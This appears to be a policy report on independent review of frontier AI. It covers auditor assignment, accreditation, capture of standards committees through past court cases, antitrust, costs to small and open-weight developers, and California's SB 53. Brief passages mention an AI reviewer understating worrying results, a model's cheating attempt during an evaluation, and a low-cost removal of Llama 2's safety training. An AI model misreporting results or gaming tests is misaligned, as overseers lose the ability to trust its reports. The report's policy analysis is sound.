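In Gujarat, legal limits on pollution made it clear what counted as a false "pass", and the Board could punish factories that exceeded them. AI has no equivalent of either. An AI reviewer is also more likely to leave out an awkward test or understate a worrying result than to invent a number. Repeating the reported tests would not reveal an omission, so the second team should choose some tests of its own.

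### Company choice, state assignment or a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed the closest American equivalent of the Gujarat system. The group's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to companies. Developers would opt in to paying the fees.

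| | Company choice | State assignment | Federal clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves reviewers | No one, or a registry such as California's | The state, through licences | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Who chooses | The developer | State officials | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays | The developer, or the reviewer's donors | Probably the developer | A pool of industry fees |
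| Can a developer avoid it? | Yes, unless the law requires review | Not if the law requires review | Yes, while the fees are optional |
| Main strength | Quick to arrange, and reviewers can specialise | The reviewer doesn't need to please the developer | Removes both the choice and the direct fee |
| Main weakness | The reviewer wants to be invited back | Officials may pick a team without the right skills | The developer with most to hide can stay out |

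Letting companies choose their reviewers has advantages in a new field. OpenAI could assign scheming to Apollo and test design to Transluce because it knew what each did well, which a state official might not know. Compulsory review can also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

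The clearinghouse handles payment better. Caroline Siegel Singh, one of its two designers, wants companies and governments to pool funds for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed that idea. But an optional pool would miss the companies that most need review. The designers also worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and a clearinghouse under federal oversight would have the same problem.

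A compulsory version would be better. Every large developer would pay into the pool, and the clearinghouse would choose at random among reviewers qualified for the particular risk. The most accurate teams would get more work, so reviewers would still have a reason to invent better tests. The law would also have to guarantee reviewers access, because otherwise developers could still decide what they see.

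### How strict accreditation could shut out new reviewers

A small research group may understand a new danger better than a large audit firm but lack the staff to write procedures, keep records and prepare for inspections. It may also need a track record to become accredited, but be unable to build one until it is accredited.

After Congress tightened the oversight of auditors in 2002, more than 600 smaller audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that the firms that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, so the public probably gained. But AI has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, so losing even five good ones would hurt.

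Small groups can join California's registry because it requires little proof of skill. But AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. This spares accountants from following two similar sets of rules, but it also makes entry easier for firms that may know little about testing models.

An accreditor can make it easier for small firms to qualify, without lowering its standards, by approving a reviewer for a single kind of test. A team of five could qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it can audit a company's security or accounts. Larger reviewers could then hire the team to do the biological testing in a broader audit.

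The accreditor could also test whether applicants can find a weakness planted in a model, and grant a provisional licence to those that do. A provisional reviewer would work alongside an established one for its first few audits, and the pool would pay both. SB 813 already calls for the state to avoid making organisations repeat similar assessments, and an accreditor could likewise accept a reviewer's existing security checks instead of demanding new ones.

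## What rules keep large companies from controlling a standards committee?

Accreditors and reviewers work from rules that a committee writes. Large AI companies can afford to send more people to that committee than anyone else, and they may also fund several of its other members. American standards bodies have dealt with both problems for decades, and two of their worst failures led to Supreme Court cases.

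### What ANSI requires of a committee

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit that accredits the organisations that write standards. It approves their texts as American National Standards if they followed its procedures. The Essential Requirements from ANSI (2025) contain five main safeguards:

- Openness: anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The organiser can't set undue financial barriers or make votes conditional on membership of any organisation.
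- Balance: no company, person or interest category may dominate. The organiser sorts voting members into categories, and must at least consider producers, users and general interest.
- Written answers: everyone who objects to a draft gets a written reply with reasons. Committee members see each unresolved objection and may change their votes.
- Consensus: in ANSI's example, more than half the members must cast a vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve.
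- Appeal: anyone harmed by a procedural decision can appeal to the organiser and then to ANSI, but has to prove the harm.

A small developer that thinks a draft test favours its larger rivals would therefore get an answer, but the answer might not be a good one. The developer could also appeal, but organisers only have to hear complaints about how the committee reached a decision, not about whether the decision was right.

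ANSI also restricts what a standard may contain. A safety standard can require independent testing, but it can't name the testing organisation or require a proprietary product. So a committee could not make every AI developer buy tests from a company that some committee members had invested in.

### How firm the one-third limit is

For safety standards, ANSI limits any interest category to one-third of a committee's seats, but the limit isn't strict. ANSI describes the figure as what the criteria have "historically" been, and an organiser can ask ANSI to approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds the limit has to look for members from other groups, but the rule doesn't require it to stop work until it finds them. Nobody has to test for dominance unless someone with a stake complains in writing.

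These rules are still current. In February, ANSI (2026) told organisers to confirm that they comply with the 2025 edition or risk losing their accreditation. An AI standards board would do better to make the limit a condition of any valid vote, because the companies with the most seats have the least reason to recruit new members quickly.

### Who pays the members of a 24-seat committee

Suppose a committee on AI test methods has 24 seats. Three leading developers hold one seat each, together 12.5% of the total. Another seven seats belong to start-ups, customers and consultants that those developers fund.

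| Category, by employer's business | Seats | Leading developers, or funded by them |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 7 | 5 |
| Customers | 6 | 2 |
| Consultants and reviewers | 6 | 3 |
| Universities and public-interest groups | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 10 |

No category has more than eight of the 24 seats, so the committee meets the one-third limit. But if the organiser groups members by financial interest, the three developers and the members they fund hold 10 seats, or 41.7%. A two-thirds vote needs 16 seats when everyone votes, and only 14 members are outside this group, so the group can block any proposal by voting together.

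That veto is worth a lot in frontier AI. If the committee can't agree on a test, the developers keep using their own.

Abstentions could let the bloc pass a standard as well as block one. If nine of the 14 other members abstain, the bloc's ten votes against the remaining five are exactly the two-thirds needed. Cutting the bloc to eight seats would help only slightly, because the other 16 members could pass a proposal over its opposition only if they all voted for it. A single abstention would leave them with 15 votes out of 23, slightly less than two-thirds. A safer rule would also require support from a majority of the members who have no financial tie to a leading developer.

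The seven funded members may not always vote with their funders. A customer that gets a discount on a model may still want strict tests for it, so the bloc has at most 10 seats. But the committee can only judge the risk if it knows who pays whom. ANSI requires members to disclose funding so that the organiser can decide whether it changes their category. When a standards writer questioned the need for this information, ANSI replied that even people who sit as individual experts represent an interest, and that someone pays for them to take part. The rule sets no funding threshold for moving a consultant into the developers' category.

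The leading developers also have financial ties to one another. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If each of these companies had a seat on the committee, the four seats would not represent separate interests.

### How steel companies packed a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the Code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes called conduit. The company Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was scientific reason to worry that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire.

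One of the association's expert panels approved the plastic conduit. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting, where any member who attended could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). They recruited 230 people, including the wife of an Allied sales director, and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied alone brought 155 of them.

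Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents, and none spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members backed the plastic by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand.

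Indian Head sued. The jury accepted that Allied had not broken the association's rules and had acted partly because it genuinely believed the plastic was unsafe, but still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that adopt the Code, and the law generally protects such lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two in 1988, although it called the case a close one.

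Under a U.S. Supreme Court ruling, an AI company may lobby governments together with its rivals, run publicity campaigns and argue its scientific case before a standards body, but it may be liable if it stacks the body with voters who share its interest in shutting out a competitor. The jury's findings in that case also show that a real safety concern doesn't excuse stacking the vote. A developer of closed models could sincerely fear open-weight ones and still have a commercial reason to exclude them.

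The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. It now lets people vote at the meeting only if they joined at least 180 days earlier, which makes it harder for a company that learns late of a threatening proposal to pack the meeting with new members.

### How two committee officers harmed a competitor

The other case did not require a crowd. It involved the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay so that bubbles and surges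 in the water would not shut down the boiler unnecessarily.

John James, an M&M vice-president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. They decided to send ASME a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, and another M&M executive signed it, according to *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011).

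ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, not knowing that he had helped write it. As chairman, he could answer such questions without consulting the subcommittee if he called the answer unofficial. Hardin replied that a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and M&M's sales staff used it to suggest that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

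Hydrolevel found out and demanded a correction. By then James had succeeded Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but helped draft part of its answer. The June 1972 correction said a time delay was acceptable if the device still cut off the fuel before the water fell too low. It came too late to win back many customers.

James's role came out at a Senate hearing a few years later, and Hydrolevel sued but went bankrupt before the trial. M&M and the insurer settled for roughly $800,000 in total. ASME went to trial, arguing that it should not be liable for what volunteers did without its approval.

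In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the society had lent its officers its reputation and was best placed to stop them from abusing it. If the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible. Hoke puts the final judgment against ASME at $4.5 million.

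### Agenda, chair and secretariat

A limit on seats would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the full subcommittee never saw the first letter. ASME and other standards bodies have since changed their procedures to require consensus on interpretations as well as on standards. AI committees will need the same rule, because questions of interpretation that look minor can change results. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether a cheating attempt counted as a failure.

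Rules on conflicts of interest should cover the people who run a committee as well as those who vote. Before each meeting, members could declare any income, shares, grants or free computing credits received from a developer in the past three years, and the committee could publish the list. Members should not draft or vote on the committee's answer to a question they helped write, or to one about a product that their employer sells or competes with, but they could still give evidence. This rule would have barred Hardin from answering a letter he had helped to write, and James from helping to draft the correction.

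ANSI requires public notice of each new project, but the committee's leaders can still leave an awkward subject off the agenda for years. To prevent this, any four of the 24 members could have the right to force a discussion and a vote. The chair should also rotate between interest categories. When the chair changed at ASME, the position went from one of the letter's authors to the other.

A committee also needs staff to take minutes, write drafts and schedule votes. A developer that lends staff for this work gains influence without using a seat. A paid secretariat would avoid that, and a compulsory levy like the one that funds US audit oversight could pay for it. A public laboratory, such as the one for computing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could also do the job. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) explain how that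 laboratory develops standards under ANSI's rules by polling interested parties instead of convening a committee. However, NIST also runs the federal AI testing centre, so its staff would face the same political pressure as the centre's.

### What rival AI developers may agree on

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When companies set a standard together, courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards bodies and spares them triple damages if they notify the authorities of their work. The law does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers a body only if its procedures include openness, balance and a right of appeal.

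One lawsuit involved a situation similar to that of AI reviewers. In 2018 NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued several software makers and their testing-standards group. It accused them of agreeing to boycott testers that did not follow the group's standard. The group claimed protection under the 2004 law, and the Justice Department questioned whether its membership was balanced enough to qualify. NSS Labs ended the case in 2019, before any court decided whether there was a boycott.

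The table gives a rough idea of where the risk begins for AI developers, though a court would look closely at the facts.

| Agreement between rival developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A common definition of a safety incident | Low |
| A shared test method that anyone can use, written by a balanced committee | Low |
| Exchanging details of cyberattacks and security flaws | Low, unless they also exchange prices or product plans |
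| Refusing to work with reviewers who use another method | High |
| Refusing to supply developers that lack a certificate | High |
| Fixing release dates, prices or the pace of training | High |

The first three agreements help each company make its own decisions, while the last three replace those decisions with a joint one. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court noted that courts look more strictly at joint efforts to enforce a standard than at the standard itself. This poses a problem for the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would need some way to enforce its rules. The companies would be much safer from antitrust suits if a public body enforced the rules, because those suits can't challenge federal agencies' standards.

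There is little official guidance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral reported in July 2026 that the agencies had not replaced them. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, so the exemption would change little but could reassure cautious lawyers.

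A broader exemption would be harder to justify. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for one a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. That may be too harsh on people who sincerely want to slow down. Still, an agreement to train models more slowly is hard to distinguish from an agreement to limit output. Only a government can make such a decision for everyone and answer to voters for it.

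### Whether balance changes outcomes

No study appears to compare similar standards written with and without a balance rule. The closest research is on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The economist Timothy Simcoe linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts between commercial interests as the internet became a business. So the mix of interests on a committee can affect how fast it works, but his result doesn't show that a limit on seats produces better standards.

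In the fire association case, the mix of voters decided the result, since the recruits turned a large majority for the plastic into a narrow defeat. The association already had members from labour, insurance, universities and the fire service, but that variety did not protect it because nothing limited how many voters one industry could bring. In the ASME case, by contrast, two officers did the damage without a vote.

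Members from outside the largest companies can at least raise subjects that would otherwise go unmentioned. ISHN's *ANSI safety health program standard effort keeps rolling* describes a committee writing a workplace safety standard that split over whether employers should have to pay for safety training. Most large companies already did, but small ones might not have been able to afford it. Some business representatives also feared that the standard would require outside audits and become a "consultant's full-employment act". Reviewers on an AI committee would also gain from compulsory reviews, so they would not be neutral even if they took no money from developers.

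An attendance list doesn't show whether any of these people changed the text. To show this, a committee could publish every vote, the objections that led to changes, and the objections it rejected. If the developers' bloc never lost a vote in three years, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the committee was balanced in practice. Outsiders can't check this for the European committee JTC 21, because the Commission says it has no record of whom the experts work for.

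### Whether balance removes the experts

Developers can object that strict balance would fill a committee with people who don't understand frontier models, and their engineers know things about training and safeguards that nobody else knows. But a one-third limit would still leave developers eight votes out of 24, and any number of their engineers could draft text, present data or explain why a test fails. In the fight over plastic conduit, the expert panel backed the new product, but the packed meeting overruled it.

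The limit could do more harm among reviewers, because many of them depend on developers for access or computing credits. If any benefit from a developer put a member in the developers' bloc, even METR, which refuses developers' money but has used their free credits, would count as part of the bloc. The committee might then lose the outsiders best able to challenge the developers' engineers.

A workable rule would count shares, consulting fees and investments towards the bloc once they exceed a low threshold, such as 5% of a member's annual income. Credits that a reviewer uses only to test the donor's models should go on the public list without changing the reviewer's category. A developer could still favour friendly reviewers with generous credits, so the secretariat should compare what each reviewer receives.

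The committee could also vary the limit on developers' seats by subject. Developers' engineers could hold half the seats in a working group that drafts a test for cheating, as long as a balanced committee votes on the result. They should get no extra seats for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, because lay members can judge that too, perhaps in funded public-interest seats.

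## How can smaller and open-weight developers take part and comply?

Limiting the leading developers' seats on a standards committee leaves room for smaller companies, but a start-up can take part only if it can spare an engineer for the meetings. Taking part also doesn't reduce what the start-up may later have to pay for the review that the standard requires.

### What a seat on a committee costs

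Fees are usually the smallest part of the cost of helping to write standards. For work on ISO standards, Britain's national standards body charges committee members nothing, Germany's asks for an annual contribution, and French rules forbid charging independent companies with fewer than 250 employees. Early drafts are hard to get, because they normally go only to experts whom a national body has nominated. Everyone else can comment on a later draft, when the main choices are harder to change.

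Staff time costs much more. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year to employ and spends one day a week on the committee, that is $80,000 a year, and two meetings abroad might add $8,000. A company with $20 million in revenue could probably afford this. But if only three of its employees understand safety testing, it would lose a fifteenth of their combined time, while a company with 300 such employees would hardly notice the loss.

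Reserved seats, like those FINRA keeps for small brokers, guarantee small firms a vote but don't fund their representatives' time. Grants can help, such as those from the EU-funded StandICT programme, which supports European specialists who work on digital standards. But a start-up with a grant still has to do without its engineer for the day. Small companies can also share a representative. The EU co-finances Small Business Standards, an association that sends experts to technical committees on behalf of small firms. Five AI start-ups that split the $88,000 would pay less than $18,000 each, but they might not agree on what their representative should say about open weights.

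Commenting remotely is the cheapest way for smaller developers to take part. The Internet Engineering Task Force has no membership fee and confirms its decisions on public mailing lists, so an engineer can object from home. But on most committees, a commenter has no vote. An AI committee could reserve two votes for smaller developers, one of them for open-weight developers, and pay the people who hold them. It could also publish every draft for free, so that companies without a seat can warn their representative of problems before the committee votes.

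### How the cost of a review falls on small companies

The work in a review depends mostly on the model and its risks, not on the developer's revenue. A $5 million review would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

Comparing the cost of a review with a developer's revenue can exaggerate the burden, though. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of that size takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can raise $140 million for computing can probably raise another $5 million for a review, even if its revenue is small. Newer chips do the same work for less money, so the review will become a larger share of the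 total cost. If a law also covered companies far below the threshold, the burden would be worst for them.

The cost of computing for the tests is also harder for small companies to cover. OpenAI could give METR free credits for the Hugging Face investigation, but a start-up that rents its servers would have to buy the computing from a cloud provider.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, offers some of the best evidence on how compulsory audits affect companies of different sizes. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment.

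In an early comparison reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. These fees cover the whole audit, which would take a larger share of small companies' revenue even without section 404.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, came closer to isolating the effect by following 98 companies as they lost their exemption from section 404(b). In GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It also rose by $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after. The sample doesn't represent all US companies, and audit fees don't include staff time. One biotechnology company expected to pay its auditor an extra $500,000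 a year and spend another $400,000 internally.

Costs can also rise without a new rule. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials said their standard had not changed since 2007. Both accounts could be true if auditors now do more work to satisfy the PCAOB's inspectors.

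### What happened to the exempt companies

Three groups don't need the outside check:

- companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares;
- companies with $75 million to $700 million in such shares but less than $100 million in annual revenue;
- "emerging growth companies" with revenue below $1.235 billion, for at most five years.

Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 4% of emerging growth companies, which are exempt from the outside check, corrected a material error in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the check. But the rate for other exempt companies was only 2.5%, so the exemption alone doesn't explain the higher rate. Young companies may have weaker controls. The check also misses many problems. In one study that GAO reviewed, auditors had given an early warning at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts.

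Several exempt companies told regulators that they would spend the savings on research. Allen (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that section 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies of any size. This supports giving new companies time to prepare, but a five-year grace period would be risky in AI because a young company could train a dangerous model in its first year.

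### SB 53's thresholds for revenue and computing power

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

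To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Threshold | Dangerous developer it can miss | Harmless developer it can burden | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale | A rich company whose experimental model is weak | Mostly |
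| Training compute | An efficient developer, or one that trains a small model on a larger model's answers | A developer that used a lot of computing power badly | Yes |
| Capability | A developer whose model does better in use than in the test | A developer whose model sets off a false alarm | No |

The AI company Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

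The compute threshold can miss even well-known models. The committee's analysis lists R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as an example of a frontier model. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The later training that produced R1 added relatively little. The law would not have covered a dangerous model that DeepSeek trained the same way, though this doesn't mean that R1 was dangerous.

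California's 2025 expert report preferred to combine several measures, including capability, the number of users and the level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Capability is the measure closest to the danger, but a developer would have to pay for initial tests to find out whether further tests are required. A cheap first test would make that much easier to accept.

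From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, after hearing from groups including the open-source community. The legislature would have to make any change, because it removed the attorney general's power to do so by regulation. A witness quoted in Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (2025) warned that details fixed in a statute soon become outdated. AI thresholds will probably become outdated faster than financial ones.

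California's November proposals don't yet settle whether smaller developers would need a review. The Governor announced "baseline standards for all AI developers", which might mean a review for a start-up that adapts someone else's model. But Wiblin describes the duties as falling on large frontier companies, in which case the start-up would not need one.

### What changes when the weights are public

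A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it, block a user or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this with copies that others have downloaded, so most of the review has to happen before release.

Releasing open weights conflicts with California's plan to make developers prove that they can shut down their models, because a developer can switch off its own servers but not a copy in another country. Read literally, the duty would stop covered companies from publishing weights. Legislators may want that for the most dangerous models, but they should decide it openly. If they don't want it, they could limit the duty to copies under the developer's control and require stricter tests before release.

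SB 53 already covers the release of weights, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Its incident-reporting rule suits open-weight models less well, because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and the developer may never discover one that happens on someone else's computer.

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A reviewer who tests only the published version would miss much of the risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, its staff trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability level.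 Few small developers could run such a test.

Some safeguards are harder to remove. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. It could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, so filtering doesn't replace a review.

Lawmakers also have to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at $10 million in fine-tuning costs, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The European Commission's guidelines set it at a third of the original model's training compute. Both thresholds spare ordinary users who adapt a model for customer service, but they are far above the $200 it took to remove Llama 2's safeguards. A better rule would depend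 on what the modifier did. A company that publishes a version without safeguards should have to test it, however little it spent.

Public weights also help reviewers, because a second team can repeat a test without depending on the developer's goodwill.

### What open-weight developers want

Open-weight developers have taken different positions on regulation. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because the bill could hold a developer responsible for what others did with its model. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, argued in 2023 that Europe should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. Mistral still signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused to.

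DeepSeek acknowledged in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections. It rated the model's own safety as moderate and found that safety improved when a separate system filtered risky conversations. People who download the weights can leave that filter out.

Mistral, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates were among 16 companies that promised before a 2024 summit in Seoul to define intolerable risks and publish how they would avoid them. None of the three was on METR's later list of twelve developers with a published safety policy. These open-weight developers outside the United States have accepted some common rules in principle, but so far they have given reviewers little to check.

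### Separating the depth of a review from its price

Under SB 53, how much a developer must disclose depends on its revenue. It would be safer to base the depth of a review on the model's capability, and use the developer's resources only to decide who pays. The figures below are illustrative.

| Model | Review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any new general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 operations | Standard automated tests with published results | $25,000 |
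| One that shows signs of a dangerous ability | Outside review of that ability, including attempts to remove safeguards if the weights will be public | $500,000 |
| One close to the most capable models | Full review of the model and the company | $5 million |

A developer could pay for its own review up to 1% of its annual revenue or computing budget, whichever is larger, and an industry pool could cover the rest. A developer with $20 million in revenue and a $30 million computing budget would pay at most $300,000. The pool would add $200,000 for the middle review or $4.7 million for the full one. Counting the computing budget ensures that a rich laboratory without sales still pays toward its reviews.

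The largest developers would object to subsidising competitors, and a few full reviews would use up a small pool. But the public benefits from knowing whether a model is dangerous, whoever built it. The first test also has to be reliable, because a model that wrongly passes it would get no further review.

### Shared test facilities and the CalCompute surcharge

A shared laboratory could run the tests that small developers can't afford. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but users must supply their own computing power. California's proposed public cloud, CalCompute, could provide some.

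The state left the project out of its budget in May, and an independent group then formed the planning consortium with the Government Operations Agency's approval. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the consortium should describe the state's existing resources by 1 January. Its director, Daniel Romo, supports using CalCompute for safety tests but sees those tests as a small part of giving communities some control over AI.

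In its November report, the agency recommends that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced models, paid for by the proposed surcharge on review fees. If developers paid $24 million a year in fees, a 5% surcharge would raise $1.2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 600,000 chip-hours, or about 68 chips all year. This would be enough to test many open-weight models, but not to run a major public cloud.

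For now the surcharge might raise almost nothing, because audits in California are still voluntary. Even if reviews became compulsory, the surcharge would tax an activity the state wants more of. A levy on large developers' AI revenue would provide steadier funding and wouldn't add to start-ups' costs. The state budget is another possible source, since CalMatters reported that Governor-elect Becerra said during his campaign that he supported funding CalCompute.

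CalCompute would help most with open-weight models, because researchers can load them onto any suitable machine. For a closed model, they would still need the developer's permission.

### One review for several authorities

A small developer could pay for one good review but not three, since three separate $5 million reviews would take 75% of $20 million in revenue. Tam describes different duties in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, so some overlap is likely as these laws develop.

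Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan, though each regulator still makes its own decisions. AI authorities could likewise share a reviewer's measurements while each applied its own acceptance level. They should also repeat some of the tests, because a mistake in a shared review would mislead all of them.

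SB 53 takes a small step in this direction. The state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that chose the federal rule and broke it would also be breaking state law. This applies only to incident reports, so it wouldn't yet spare developers a second review.

### Whether standards protect the largest companies

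Evidence from another digital market supports the fear that regulation strengthens large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which technology suppliers websites used after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers and the market was 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but a start-up could fail in that time.

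The history of SB 53 is harder to reconcile with a plan to shut out rivals. Anthropic supported the bill even though the bill put the heaviest duties on large developers. Several business and technology groups opposed it or demanded changes. Legislators then removed an audit requirement that would have applied to the biggest companies too.

Exempting small companies has its own danger. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation. SAFA's planners face the same problem if they leave many open-source developers out of their first assessments. A cheap test for every capable model would cost small companies much less than a full review and show which exemptions were unsafe.

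Someone could still remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and post the result anonymously. Regulators may never find that person, so reviewers of the original model have to assume that somebody will try.

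## How can the public and civil society take part?

People exposed to the risks of frontier AI can say what a test should protect and how much protection is enough, though few of them could check a biology test themselves. A small developer can argue over a standard because it will have to follow it, but most of these people have never built or bought a frontier model.

### What the public can decide

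Any standard must settle which harms count, how much risk is tolerable, who should bear it, and what companies and reviewers must publish. These questions depend more on judgement than on technical training. California's plan, for example, covers only single catastrophic events, so it would probably exclude a model that cost 10,000 people their savings one at a time. Members of the public have as much right as machine-learning engineers to say whether it should exclude such harm.

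Juries already work this way. Jurors decide whether a surgeon was negligent after hearing doctors disagree, and nobody asks them to operate.

There is a good case for leaving technical questions about testing to specialists. A layperson is unlikely to notice that a test's answers have leaked into a model's training data, or that a trial is too small to detect a 5-point difference, so putting those questions to a vote would produce worse tests. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, so leaving a question to specialists can mean leaving it to the developers.

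### A fraud test that hides who bears the risk

Some technical choices also involve value judgements that specialists may not notice. In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, Nonnecke (2024) points out that the way an auditor makes a risk measurable affects which risks anyone investigates. She adds that NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias in AI, and that correcting one may create another.

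Suppose a standard says that a model may talk users into a harmful financial decision in no more than 1% of test conversations. A reviewer runs 10,000 conversations with these invented results:

| Users | Conversations | Harmful decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 70 and over | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The model passes if the limit applies to the average and fails if the limit applies to each age group. The 95% confidence interval for older users runs from about 4% to 7%, so a statistician can confirm that the gap is real. But statistics can't settle whether older people should face 11 times the risk so that everyone else can have the product sooner.

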